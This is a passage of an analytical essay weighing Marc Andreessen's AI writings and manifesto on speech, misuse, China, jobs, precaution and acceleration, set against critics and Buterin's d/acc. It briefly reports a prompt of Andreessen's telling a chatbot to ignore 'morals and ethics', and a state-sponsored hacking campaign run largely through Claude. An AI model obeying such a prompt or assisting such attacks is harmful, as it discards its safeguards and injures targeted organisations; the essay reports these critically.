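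WIRED observed that Andreessen never denied that AI would spread hate speech and misinformation; he argued only that policing such content would be fraught. Jacobs noticed that Andreessen became sceptical about human values only when someone proposed to constrain AI with them. Earlier in the essay, he had promised that AI tutors would be infinitely patient and compassionate, as if everyone agreed on what those words meant.

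Somebody has to choose how a chatbot answers moral and political questions, and a few companies now choose for more than a billion people. Andreessen accepted that some limits are necessary, such as those on child pornography and incitement to violence. But he feared that any system of restrictions would grow, and he called the slippery slope "an inevitability". Meta, on whose board he sits, provided a counterexample in January 2025 when it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on speech.

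Governments have given Andreessen better grounds for concern than activists have. China's 2023 rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that set ideological conditions for the models federal agencies buy. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War fell out over Anthropic's limits on military uses of Claude. a16z republished a conversation in which Thompson discussed the dispute as a conflict between AI companies and the state.

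These cases support having many competing models and public rules about how they behave. A developer would still need alignment to make a model respect free speech. Andreessen also tries to steer models as a user. Futurism reported on a prompt of his that tells a chatbot to ignore "morals and ethics" and not to be "politically correct".

### Criminals, laws and defence

Andreessen accepted only one risk on his list as real, misuse, but he thought bans were hopeless because AI is made of math and code and, unlike plutonium, is easy to get. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, has since drawn much the same contrast with nuclear material, according to Slashdot's *'Asimov Was Right' About Rules For Robots, Says Ex-US Cyber Director*. The contrast holds for models that anyone can download, but it works less well for training the most capable ones, which takes enormous numbers of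 scarce chips in buildings that are hard to hide.

Instead of bans, Andreessen proposed using AI for defence and enforcing existing laws, which already prohibit hacking and making bioweapons. The law is little help against a foreign government. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI.

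Anthropic caught the group because it could monitor how customers used its model. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including scams, surveillance and biological misuse. A developer can't monitor a model that an attacker runs on their own computers. Andreessen wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, so his plan gives up this safeguard for the models that criminals can most easily adapt.

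His hopes for AI in defence have held up better. Schneier (2026) noted in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and then fixed them.

However, a fix protects only the computers that have installed it, and many devices, such as old routers, never receive one. Attackers can also use similar models to look for flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

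The best experiment so far in biology supports Andreessen's calm about misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But the trial tested beginners using models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about trained biologists or the much stronger models of late 2026. Defence is also slower in biology than in software, since a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a patch.

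### China and the plan

Andreessen ranked Chinese dominance above every other risk because, he argued, the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread that system abroad through telecoms networks, loans and consumer apps. In response, he quoted Ronald Reagan's line about the Cold War, "We win, they lose."

Andreessen ends the June essay with a plan that puts conditions on his call to build AI as fast as possible. He argues that governments shouldn't protect big AI companies from competition, and that the state should neither obstruct nor help startups. He wants open-source AI to spread freely. He also wants governments and companies to extend their joint work on defence to disease, malnutrition and climate change, and to drive Western AI to dominance everywhere, "including ultimately inside China itself".

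Some of these aims conflict. A model that anyone may download is also available to the Chinese government. The United States has tried to hold back Chinese AI mainly by restricting exports of advanced chips, yet in his March 2024 tweet Andreessen listed chip restrictions among the things wrong with restricting AI. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he called it "AI's Sputnik moment" and, because it was open source, a gift to the world.

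R1, which anyone could download, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming only a few months after o1 first appeared. This supports Andreessen's warning that Chinese AI would spread around the world, and it suggests that American companies could lose their lead if they alone paused for long. It also makes lasting Western dominance look unlikely. The tests don't measure other things that matter in the rivalry, such as the supply of chips or the models that companies keep private.

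Whether speed is the right response depends on who is right in the earlier dispute about control. If people can reliably control the AI they build, the country that builds it first gains the advantage Andreessen described, but otherwise that country may get a system that serves nobody's purposes. Patel thought much of the harm from a Chinese victory would come from China's likely neglect of alignment, which is a reason for America not to neglect it either. But China's government has its own reasons to want obedient AI, so Patel may have been too pessimistic about how China would handle alignment.

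Andreessen has changed his emphasis since 2023 more than his conclusions. In *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), recorded for another podcast and posted by a16z in April, he argued that utopians and doomers both expect change to come too quickly, because the world is messy and has eight billion people. A month later, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), he told Joe Rogan that AI's long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive. In June, he told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that many of the biggest barriers to progress were institutional (Andreessen and Girishankar, *Beyond P(doom)*, 2026). He still wants those barriers removed, but he no longer expects the benefits to arrive as fast as "Why AI Will Save the World" suggested.

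## The manifesto's case for acceleration and its list of enemies

In the June essay, Andreessen answered specific fears about AI. In the manifesto, he argued that speeding up technology is right in general, so anyone who wants to slow AI down has to argue against progress itself.

### From growth to a duty

Andreessen believed that "everything good is downstream of growth". He argued that economies grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving technology, and that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited. In his view, markets reward people for inventing useful things, and competition passes most of the benefit to everyone else. He called AI a "universal problem solver" that can find cures and prevent accidents. He concluded that slowing AI would allow deaths it could have prevented, and he considered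 the ideas that slow it enemies.

Most economists would accept much of the manifesto's first half. In 1957 Robert Solow estimated that technical change explained about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949. But Solow counted as technical change all the growth that extra capital couldn't explain, including the effects of better schooling and management. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen wrote that some of the greatest steps in human progress, such as voting and civil rights, were social ideas.

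The argument is weaker where it moves from technology in general to each particular technology. Technology can make life much better overall even though some technologies, such as leaded petrol, make it worse. Nielsen cites giving up asbestos and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as examples of progress.

Andreessen argued that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates. The history of CFCs partly supports this claim, because chemical companies developed substitutes. But DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had shelved its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and the industry switched only after governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987.

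### Who keeps the gains

Andreessen argued that markets spread the benefits of innovation, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create. He concluded that innovation is "inherently philanthropic".

The figure comes from Nordhaus's 2004 paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, which used data on American non-farm businesses from 1948 to 2001. Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first captured about 7 percent of the gain from rising productivity as extra profit, and that competition reduced that share by roughly a fifth each year, leaving them with 2.2 percent of the total value.

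Andreessen reported the number correctly, but it is an average for a whole economy over half a century. It can't be used to predict what share the owners of AI will keep, especially if a few companies come to control systems that do most kinds of work. It also doesn't measure how the other 98 percent is divided among the public, or subtract harms such as pollution.

*Thoughts on techno-optimism*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (2023), endorsed the manifesto but drew a different lesson from the same fact. He argued that inventors who keep so little of the value they create have too little reason to invent, so governments should fund more research. Andreessen's statistic therefore supports a larger role for the state, although he lists "statism" among his enemies.

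### Jobs and comparative advantage

In the June essay, Andreessen argued that AI would not cause mass unemployment, and that the fear of it rests on the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that the amount of work is fixed. When machines make something cheaper, people have money left to spend on other things, and producing those things creates jobs. This is standard economics, and James Pethokoukis, whose book Andreessen had endorsed, titled his defence of the manifesto *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*. But if AI can also do the new jobs, there may be little work for people even as the total amount grows.

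In the manifesto, Andreessen argued that in a properly free market, David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology".

Suppose an hour of AI time produces 100 reports or 50 repairs, and an hour of human time produces 1 report or 2 repairs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up two reports for every repair it makes, while a person gives up only half a report. If people take over 50 repairs, they spend 25 hours and write 25 fewer reports, and the AI uses the hour it saves to write 100 more. The economy gets the same number of repairs and 75 more reports.

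This explains why people may still find work, but their wage depends on how scarce AI time is. If anyone can rent unlimited AI hours at $10 each, an AI repair costs 20 cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that for one. A person who does two repairs an hour can then earn at most 40 cents an hour. If scarcity raises the price of an AI hour to $1,000, an AI repair costs $20 and the same person can earn up to $40 an hour.

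Andreessen could reply that AI will make goods cheap too. If AI costs $10 an hour and a report costs 10 cents, a worker earning $0.40 an hour can buy four reports with an hour's pay instead of writing one. But workers also need food and housing, which require land and energy, and data centres compete for both. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 but about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

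Unlike horses, people can retrain, own shares and vote for benefits. Andreessen accepted that markets can pay for a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. But he rejected a universal basic income, the most obvious remedy if wages fell below the cost of living, because he thought it would turn people into "zoo animals".

Andreessen also claimed that 300 years of history prove that technology raises wages. Wages did rise enormously over that period, but workers sometimes waited a long time for the gains. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent.

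The employment studies of 2026 have mixed results. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement in the United States, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure. So far these results fit Andreessen's prediction about total employment better than his promise that technology helps workers generally. They can't yet test the extreme case, in which AI is cheap and better than people at nearly everything.

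### Lives lost to delay and to haste

Andreessen's line about "a form of murder" blamed the deaths on "deceleration", which 404 Media changed to "regulation" in its headline. The two differ because regulation could also speed up the use of an AI tool, for example by making hospitals trust it.

Delaying a useful technology can kill people. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's closure of nuclear plants caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly due to pollution from the fossil fuel plants that replaced them. Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Few people were, but the pause letter covered general-purpose models, which scientists and doctors also use, so a long pause would probably have done some medical harm.

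Fortune also asked about the lives that AI could end, which Andreessen left out. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. On the very generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it for a year would result in 60 million deaths, or 0.75 percent of humanity. If that year of extra safety work cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, the delay would still save more lives on average than it lost, even without counting future generations. If AI would prevent only one million deaths a year, a reduction of one in 8,000 would be enough.

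A delay might also achieve nothing, or make matters worse by letting a less careful developer take the lead, so the calculation can't show that a pause is wise. But it does show that Andreessen's conclusion depends on the risk being close to zero, or on delay doing nothing to reduce it.

"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder if the AI was held back. This ignores intention, since people who want a pause are trying to prevent deaths. By the same reasoning, carelessly releasing an AI that kills people should also count as murder.

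### Where the precautionary principle came from

Andreessen's main historical example of a deadly idea was the precautionary principle, the rule that a possible serious harm justifies restraint even without proof. He wrote that it "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power".

Scholars usually trace the precautionary principle to West Germany in the early 1970s, where officials developed the *Vorsorgeprinzip* (roughly, the principle of foresight) mainly to deal with air pollution. West Germany's 1959 nuclear law had already required precautions against damage, but it was also meant to promote nuclear power, and the country opened most of its reactors in the 1970s and 1980s. The principle spread abroad through agreements on North Sea pollution and reached the United Nations' Rio Declaration in 1992. By then, American utilities had ordered no new reactors for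 more than a decade.

Andreessen's account of the origin is wrong, but his complaint about nuclear power is stronger. Coal has killed far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity. Ezra Klein, in a New York Times column excerpted on the blog New Savanna in *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism* (2023), agreed that nuclear regulation had been too heavy-handed. He added that nuclear power had met similar problems in countries with very different regulators, and that Andreessen ignored the great advances in solar, wind and batteries that public policy had helped bring about. Elle Griffin, in *Yes, I am a techno-optimist*, also thought regulation was holding nuclear power back but didn't want the industry to go unregulated.

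Andreessen also claimed that the precautionary principle would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire. That is fair to a strict version that forbids everything until someone proves it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that such a rule contradicts itself, because doing without a technology is also risky. Under the milder version in the Rio Declaration, governments shouldn't use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

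### The list of enemies

Andreessen said his enemies were ideas, not people. He described a "mass demoralization campaign" that had lasted six decades and listed twelve names for it. Four concern the environment and growth: "sustainability", "Sustainable Development Goals", "de-growth" and "the limits of growth". Four come from business and investment: "ESG" (environmental, social and governance standards), "social responsibility", "stakeholder capitalism" and "risk management". The other four are "existential risk", "Precautionary Principle", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics".

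The manifesto never uses the term "AI safety". Its list of enemies includes "trust and safety", but that term refers to online platforms' work policing abuse and harmful content, not to making AI systems safe. The list also includes "existential risk", which, together with the line about murder, leaves little doubt that Andreessen opposed slowing AI for the sake of safety.

Andreessen said that many of these ideas derived from Communism, which is implausible for several of them. The term "ESG" became known through a 2004 report that the United Nations produced with large banks and investors, and banks and insurers manage risk to stay in business. Axios pointed to the fraud trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, then under way, as an example of what happens when a company ignores risk management and ethics in pursuit of growth.

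Noah Smith defended several other enemies on Andreessen's list. Governments had paid for much of the work behind the internet and the Covid vaccines. Monopolies could afford long-term research, such as the work at Bell Labs that produced the transistor. Smith even defended bureaucracy, because competent officials could quickly approve a project that might otherwise spend years in court. He thought sustainability was part of techno-optimism too, since a civilisation that uses up what it depends on can't keep growing.

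The political communication scholar Dave Karpf, in *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* (2023), noted that many of the supposed enemies work for technology companies. He described trust and safety staff as pragmatists who ask how a product works and whom it might hurt. A platform whose users leave because of fraud and harassment doesn't advance technology much, so these staff may be helping the industry grow.

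Andreessen criticized people as well as ideas. He wrote that people "captured" by the ideas he opposed suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for a bitterness that distorts a person's values. Klein took the enemy to be anything or anyone that might limit technology. He called Andreessen's outlook "reactionary futurism" and predicted that such contempt for much of society would turn people against growth.

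### Marinetti and Land

In a passage on adventure, Andreessen paraphrased the *Futurist Manifesto*, which the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti published in 1909. He didn't name it, calling it only "a manifesto of a different time and place." Marinetti had written that poetry must be a violent assault on unknown forces, to make them bow before man. Andreessen replaced poetry with technology. He also listed Marinetti among his patron saints.

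Marinetti's manifesto glorified war as well as machines, and he co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto in 1919. Karpf took the quotation, along with the praise of Nick Land, as a sign that Andreessen sympathised with fascists, which goes further than the evidence. Andreessen listed authoritarianism among his enemies and wanted liberal democracies to be strong, and his patron saints also include Bertrand Russell, a socialist. He took from Marinetti a style that treats aggression as a virtue and nature as something to conquer. It was still odd to quote Marinetti without naming him or saying what his movement led to.

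Land contributed more of the argument. In the 1990s he described capitalism and technology as a single self-accelerating process. He later became a leading writer of the "Dark Enlightenment", a movement hostile to democracy and equality, which is why Vice objected to his inclusion in Andreessen's list of patron saints.

Andreessen adopted Land's idea of a self-reinforcing machine but drew the opposite conclusion. Land expected the process to escape human control and leave humanity behind, and he welcomed this. His prediction about control is therefore closer to the doomers' than to Andreessen's. Andreessen wrote that the machine "works for us" and may be "the most pro-human thing there is", but he offered no argument for why a process that continually strengthens itself would go on serving people.

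### One dial or many directions

Four months before the manifesto, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tried to explain why intelligent people such as Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen made what he considered very poor arguments about AI risk. He guessed that they saw public debate as a single "dial of progress" and believed that any warning turns it down for everything, including housing and energy, because a careful exception for AI is politically unworkable. Someone who believes this will cheer for progress at every opportunity and care less about whether each argument is sound. Mowshowitz discussed the theory on EconTalk (2023) that June.

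He thought the theory was partly true, and said he would turn the dial up himself if he could, despite the danger from AI. But he didn't think nuance was hopeless. During the pandemic, people who cared about details got somewhat better policies on masks and outdoor activities, even while everyone else argued over whether to do more or less. He proposed that people worried about AI campaign for faster progress in other fields, and that their opponents in return support targeted work on AI's dangers.

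This is speculation about motives, and Andreessen may simply have believed what he wrote. But the manifesto fits it well, because he treated environmentalism, corporate ethics and existential risk as one campaign. Mowshowitz is a counterexample to that grouping, because he fears extinction from AI but wants more building almost everywhere else.

Karpf argued that people can change the direction of technology as well as its speed, so he rejected the image of a dial. A government could subsidise chip factories to speed up AI while requiring audits for bias and protecting patients' privacy. AI would also develop differently if the largest profits came from weapons rather than laboratory science.

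Karpf also objected that technological optimism had already been tested. In the 1990s, writers at WIRED promised that free markets and the internet would solve environmental problems and make everyone richer. Karpf thought the results were poor, and pointed to climate change and the growing wealth of billionaires. That judgment of technology is too harsh, since extreme poverty has fallen sharply worldwide since 1990. His argument is a better answer to Andreessen's complaint that society had turned against technology, because the industry grew enormously over the same period.

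The political scientist Henry Farrell, quoted in Kevin Drum's *Progress is good*, called the manifesto an "apostolic credo for the Religion of Progress". He thought it appealed to investors and founders because of the belief that profits and progress always go together.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered the fullest alternative to the manifesto in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, which Nielsen quoted at length. Buterin agreed with Andreessen on much. He thought the benefits of technology were enormous and that even a decade of delay would do great harm.

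But Buterin considered AI different from earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that may overtake ours. He took the risk of extinction seriously but warned against speculative stories with many steps. He also worried about a future in which people survive but machines make all the important decisions, and about tyranny. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order, and robots and automated surveillance could remove that check.

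He also denied that pursuing profit would be enough to produce the right technologies. He proposed d/acc, a form of acceleration in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He argued that people should speed up the technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack.

The link between defence and democracy is central to the idea. People can have more freedom where defence is easy, because they have less need for a powerful authority to protect them, and such an authority may come to threaten them itself. Buterin's example was Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade while its people could still trade with their neighbours.

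He described four kinds of defence. The first protects people against large physical threats, for instance with infrastructure that keeps working in a war. The second protects them against disease, with cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines. The third protects them against hackers, with secure software and cryptography. The fourth helps people judge information without a central censor. Community Notes on Twitter does this by publishing corrections that users who usually disagree with each other find helpful.

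Buterin's distrust of concentrated power also led him to dislike AI safety plans that would give a small group control of the most advanced systems. He preferred tools that keep people involved in an AI's reasoning, eventually including brain-computer interfaces. In a January 2025 follow-up, he supported making people legally liable for harm from AI. If that proved too weak, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

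Andreessen had also proposed using AI for defence, but he wanted to accelerate everything else too. Choosing which technologies to accelerate is hard because many can be used for both defence and attack. For instance, someone could learn from vaccine research how to make a virus more dangerous.

Another difficulty is that companies tend to supply too little clean air and secure software, because both protect many people who never pay for them. Nielsen noted that Buterin had left open how to change markets to correct this.

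Nielsen also questioned Buterin's claim that competition would push humans aside. He pointed out that computers have played chess far better than people for years, yet people still run the game and hold the world championship. But chess organisers can exclude computers from a tournament, while a company or an army can't count on its rivals not to use them.
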